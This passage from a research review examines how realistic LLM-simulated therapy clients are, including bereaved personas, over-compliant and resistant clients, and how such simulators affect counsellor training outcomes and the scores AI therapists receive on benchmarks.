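The patients in these studies fear for their own health, which isn't the same as mourning someone. Simulated clients who are bereaved include Alex, the Adaptive Virtual Patient whose brother has died, and Theo, from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). Theo is a 31-year-old warehouse worker whose partner had a miscarriage three months ago. Everyone has been looking after her, and he isn't sure his own grief counts. His profile includes instructions to write short messages and play down his pain mid-sentence.

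Theo is a much more specific persona than "a grieving father", but he is designed to test how chatbots respond to him. No published study appears to have compared simulated bereaved clients with real bereaved people over a long conversation.

Research on other simulated clients can fill part of the gap, because findings about how models talk don't depend on a diagnosis and so probably apply to grief. In the study by Sim and colleagues, experts found that a distressed client played by GPT-4o was too agreeable, shallow in content, and more grammatical than a real person.

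*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that played patients with respiratory complaints. The human role-players used 1.12 interjections per turn, such as fillers and hesitations, while the models used between 0.48 and 0.96. All ten models also stayed closer in meaning to what the doctor had just said than the humans did. This could be a particular problem when portraying shock, since people who have just had terrible news may not take in the next question.

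*The Average Patient* documents models' tendency to play the typical sufferer. This probably extends to grief as well, since a profile that says only "recently widowed" gives the model few details to work with. A model that portrays a depressed client as hopeful too soon may do the same with a widower.

The figures for simulated depression can't be applied to grief. Psychologists in the study by Wang and colleagues rated the depression personas an average of 3.84 out of 5 on four items, including the realism of the symptoms and the way the patient processed information. Those ratings are weak evidence of how well models portray yearning or bittersweet memories. Most mourners also don't have a disorder. According to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, about 10 per cent of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, and 49 per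 cent after an unnatural or traumatic one. A simulated widower who shows severe symptoms in every line may therefore be less realistic than one who also talks at length about practical matters such as his pension.

Consistency measures also need more care when the simulated person is grieving. If a severely depressed client suddenly takes pleasure in the thought of a trip to the coast, that may be persona drift, but a bereaved man could feel the same pleasure and be in tears a minute later.

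Researchers could compare simulated conversations with the real crisis-line conversations about grief that Gong and colleagues analysed, counting how often mourners in each change the subject, laugh or return to the death.

### Silence, crying and voice

Much of what a grieving person does in a counselling room is nonverbal, and in a text chat the model has to describe it or leave it out. Oron's replies included bracketed notes, for instance that his face had turned pale and he was staring at the floor. These notes give students something to respond to, but they also point out cues that a student looking at the scan might miss with a real patient.

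Silence is even harder to portray, because a model can't pause by writing text. Theo's profile calls for long pauses between messages, so the software would have to delay them. The heart-failure patients always answered after about three seconds, whatever the doctor had just told them. A row of dots can suggest hesitation, but a trainee reading it doesn't have to sit through a silence or resist the urge to fill it.

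Speech restores some of this. Weisman and colleagues reported that the inflections in Olivia's voice matched the emotion in her words. One student in the later trial found her voice and emotions authentic, though another said it "sounded a bit too AI". Residents who typed to Rueda and colleagues' simulated psychiatric patients gave low ratings, which also hints that speaking helps, but nobody has tested the same grieving client in both text and speech.

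Adding a voice doesn't necessarily change how the client reacts. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) describes a system in which software transcribes the therapist's speech, GPT-4o writes the patient's answer, and a separate program reads it aloud through an animated figure. Olivia's calls also relied on transcription and a synthetic voice. The patient can sound upset, but the model writing the words receives only a transcript, so "I'm so sorry" reaches it as the same text whether a trainee says it warmly or mumbles it.

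## What unrealistic clients do to training and to tests of AI therapists

A simulated client's flaws matter only if they change what trainees learn or how AI therapists score. A few studies have measured the effect on trainees. Most of the evidence on tests of AI therapists comes from simulated customers and chatbot users.

### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a randomised trial with 94 novices in the United States and Britain, all with less than a year of counselling experience. Each novice chatted by text with three clients played by GPT-4o, which was given highly rated profiles and expert rules from Roleplay-doh. The first and third chats lasted 10 minutes each and measured the novice's skills before and after a 20-minute practice chat with the second client. During the practice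 chat, about half of the novices could also read AI feedback on each of their messages, with a suggested alternative where the message needed work.

Classifiers trained on experts' labels then estimated the share of each novice's messages that used a skill well. For suggestions, they estimated the share that used the skill badly. The table shows the change in these shares, in percentage points, between the first and last chats. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

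| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 15.0* |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7* | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Novices who practised without feedback became less empathetic. The third client may have caused part of this decline, being less open about feelings and so prompting more factual questions. But both groups met that client, so feedback caused the 15-point gap between them. The evidence that feedback improved reflections and questions is weaker, because the group without feedback did not do significantly worse on either.

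Louie and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to the simulated clients may explain the rest of the pattern. The instructions told the clients to resist advice, and both groups gave bad advice less often. The clients responded no differently to empathetic messages, and novices with no other guidance used fewer of them. The trial can't confirm this explanation because both groups had the same clients. Suppose Dennis talks about the boiler whether a trainee recommends a bereavement group or says his evenings sound lonely. She may learn to stop recommending things, but he gives her no reason to keep noticing how he feels.

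At least 88 of the 94 novices rated each client 5 or higher out of 7 for authenticity. The group without feedback also became more confident in exploration skills, such as listening and reflecting feelings, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale. If the study had measured only realism and confidence, this practice would have looked successful, even though the novices' empathy declined.

The trial had no group that practised without AI, and its final test was another chat with GPT-4o. We therefore don't know whether the novices would have learned more from a classmate, or whether they would use the new skills with real clients.

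*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial of a spoken version of the tool in a graduate course with 25 students. After each practice session, the software randomly chose one of four review exercises. Students rated comparing their own messages with AI feedback line by line as the most useful (5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for general reflection without feedback). But they used strong questions significantly less in the session after that exercise. The researchers suggest that the students may have been trying other techniques. Seventeen of the 25 also wanted feedback from the patient's point of view, which a responsive client would partly supply by reacting.

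### What trainees do when the client tells them everything

Simulated clients also change how trainees run a session. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* compared 64 German practice chats in which a fellow student played the client with 74 in which Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, played clients from the same case studies. A classifier sorted each sentence by its purpose.

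| Share of the speaker's sentences | Human role-players | Simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores the problem | 59% | 45% |
| Client discusses solutions | 11% | 18% |
| Trainee reflects facts back | 26% | 36% |
| Trainee steers or structures the chat | 23% | 12% |
| Trainee helps to solve the problem | 18% | 19% |

Trainees asked human role-players more detailed follow-up questions than they asked simulated clients, such as how someone had joined the client's circle of friends. The simulated clients volunteered their problems, which left trainees less to draw out, and trainees steered those conversations half as much. The difference in steering may be partly due to the software, because the two sets of chats took place on different platforms and "steering" included remarks about time limits and taking turns to type. The groups of students were also partly different.

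A simulated client that discloses quickly may suit a beginner who is learning to reflect facts back, but it gives less practice in helping a reluctant client tell their story. Trainees may also hold back skills they would use with a person. In interviews for *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), trainees described the simulated client's replies as generic and emotionless. One said there was no real therapeutic relationship, but that there usually is one with a person because "I can use more of my skills".

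### How an easy client raises a therapist's score

Suppose a developer tests an AI therapist on an over-compliant Dennis. He mentions the car park in his first reply, so the therapist appears to have explored his problem well without asking a good question. When it offers a glib reassurance, he accepts it, so the mistake has no consequences. He then cheers up, as he would have with any therapist, and the therapist gets the credit. If the model playing Dennis also fills in a questionnaire about the session as him, it may rate the therapist generously too.

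*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates AI models by how a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the model change during a conversation. A model scores 0 if the user ends where they started and 1, the maximum, if the user reaches a realistic target.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Dennis starts with a distress level of 80 out of 100, and the target is 30, so he has to improve by 50 points. Let $s$ be the number of points by which a therapist would reduce a real client's distress, $b$ the improvement that would happen with any therapist, and $r$ how strongly the simulated client responds compared with a real one. The therapist's score is

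$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{b + r\,s}{50}\right)$$

A skilled therapist has $s = 35$ and a weak one has $s = 10$.

| Client | Skilled therapist | Weak therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Responds like a real client ($b=0$, $r=1$) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Recovers anyway, but still responds ($b=40$, $r=1$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recovers anyway and barely responds ($b=40$, $r=0.1$) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Resists everything ($b=0$, $r=0.1$) | 0.07 | 0.02 |

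If the simulated client recovers regardless of the therapy, both therapists can reach the maximum score, and the difference between them disappears. If the client also barely responds to the therapist, the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05. Because scores vary from session to session, detecting a gap one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many sessions. Simulated sessions are easy to run, so a developer might run that many and correctly conclude that the first therapist is better. But the weak therapist would still score 0.82 instead of the 0.20 it should get, which matters if the developer is deciding whether to release it. And if the simulated client responds best to the wrong things, such as premature advice, extra sessions make the wrong ranking look more certain.

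Checking that the questionnaire works doesn't show that simulated clients react realistically to a therapist. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI therapists, simulated clients' questionnaire answers distinguished 213 good counselling sessions from 87 poor ones. But those sessions were between people, so the transcripts already contained a human client's reactions to the counsellor. A model that can recognise a bad session from a transcript may still play a client who is content with a bad therapist.

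A test can also leave a skill unmeasured. Some of the simulated patients in *The Average Patient* had every symptom, so interviewing them could not show whether an AI interviewer would recognise that a symptom was absent.

### Agreeable customers and inflated scores

The clearest evidence of inflated scores comes from customer service. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of human and simulated customers, the AI agent (GPT-5.2) completed 63.6 per cent of its tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8 per cent at best. These simulated customers gave complete information early and seldom showed frustration, which the researchers call an "easy mode". The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and the other specialised simulators than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to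 greater realism.

On the survey, customers simulated by GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18 per cent of the scale, although they were slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. Similar leniency would affect any test in which simulated clients rate how helpful the therapist was.

The error can also go the other way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had people in four countries attempt 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers chose tasks that varied in how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with only 39 per cent of American participants on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with the simulated customer, and with 31 per cent on tasks where it had always failed.

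The second result is less surprising than it looks, because the agent's success rate on tasks chosen for failing every time could not fall any further. Over all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45 per cent of the time with Americans, against an average of 50 per cent in the simulations used to choose the tasks. But its success rate was only 39 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 51 per cent with white speakers of Standard American English. A simulation that is roughly right on average may still hide poor service to some groups. Simulated scores also depended on which model played the customer, ranging from 67 to 76 per cent for the same agent on the full set of 115 retail tasks.

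None of these results come from therapy, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. An easy client probably inflates a therapist's score for the same reasons, but we can't use customer-service figures to estimate how much.

### When developers train on the simulation

An unrealistic simulator can do more damage if developers also use it for training, because the model learns to please a kind of person who doesn't exist. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary assistant model told to play a person. Another was the same model after training on real people's messages to chatbots, much like UserLM-8b. LLM judges scored the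 conversations from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In a study with 283 participants who wanted help with writing, the assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51 per cent, about what chance would produce. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have thought the two trained assistants equally good.

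Assistants trained with a role-playing user did better on an automated benchmark when that user had varied personas and real opening messages, but they still did worse than the assistant trained with the more realistic user. Using a larger model for the role-playing user made no significant difference. In tests with the more realistic simulator, the gap between assistants also widened over the five exchanges, which is worrying for therapy, where conversations are much longer. But the assistants were small, and help with a blog post is very different from grief support.

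In *EIBench*, the closest example to therapy, Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 8B whenever a simulated user became less upset or more trusting. The model's score on their test rose from −22.4 to +22.4, and it also improved on two other tests of emotional skill, so the improvement wasn't limited to one simulator. But one of those other tests, SAGE, also uses a model as the person seeking support, and both scores could have risen because the simulated people recover easily.

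### A client who refuses everything

Making every client difficult is not a good correction for over-compliant clients. In the invented example, the client who resists everything distinguishes the two therapists no better than the one who recovers anyway and barely responds. With the resistant client, the skilled therapist scores 0.07 and looks like a failure.

Tests with resistant simulated clients are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested AI counsellors on ResistClient, a client they had trained to resist, and it resisted in 39 to 52 per cent of its replies. They conclude that the counsellors need training in handling resistance. That may be true, but without testing a skilled human counsellor on the same client, we can't tell how much of the resistance good counselling would have prevented.

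Trainees can also learn the wrong lesson. Some novices in the randomised trial welcomed the stubborn clients as preparation for real work, but one said a client's coldness had left them "a tiny bit discouraged". Another felt that the client was stuck "in a loop" of polite refusals, and said that after a few suggestions most people would claim to like one just to end the discussion. Liu and colleagues would call that compliant resistance. A client who refuses every suggestion can teach a trainee to give less advice, but not to recognise when a client is only pretending to agree or actually wants advice.

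### When an imperfect client is good enough

Defenders of simulated clients can argue that a test only needs to rank AI therapists correctly, and that a practice client only needs to teach one skill at a time. Research on search engines supports the first point. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared simulated users' rankings of ten search systems with rankings based on human relevance judgements, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Simulated users that took account of relevance scored at least 0.77 in all 12 comparisons. Measures of realistic behaviour were only moderately related to ranking accuracy, so a simulator can rank systems well without being very lifelike.

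Simulated users rank systems less reliably when the systems are close in quality. In *AutoSim* (2026), the simulated user's ranking of 12 search systems had a tau of 0.66. For the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.87 on one year's data but only 0.33 on another's, so about a third of the pairs in that second year were in the wrong order. This problem would be worst when developers compare two similar versions of an AI therapist, which they often want to do. Search is also an easier case, because a model can judge whether a document answers a query without reacting as a distressed person would.

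Training on simulated patients has had some success in a task closer to therapy. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an AI interviewer, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that was trained this way. In 60 pairs of text consultations, psychiatrists played the same patient with the trained interviewer and with the original model, without knowing which was which. The trained interviewer did better. The psychiatrists revealed important facts only if the interviewer had built rapport and asked the right questions, so it had learned more than how to please a forthcoming patient. But the psychiatrists were still acting, and gathering information for a diagnosis is a narrower task than making someone feel better.

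To show that tests with simulated clients rank AI therapists correctly, researchers would also need to test the same therapists with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) did this for other kinds of AI assistant, comparing their ratings in conversations with simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers run most of the test with simulators, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard cases with people, and report whether the ranking holds. A test of therapists should also include a deliberately poor therapist. Trained actors could replace people in distress where involving them would be unsafe.

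For training, the missing experiment would randomly assign trainees to different clients instead of different feedback. One group would practise with an over-compliant Dennis, another with a Dennis who responds to both good and bad counselling, and a third with classmates. All three groups would then counsel the same actors, and raters who didn't know how each trainee had practised would score the sessions. If the first group showed as much empathy as the second, it would be hard to argue that the over-compliant client's faults matter for teaching that skill.
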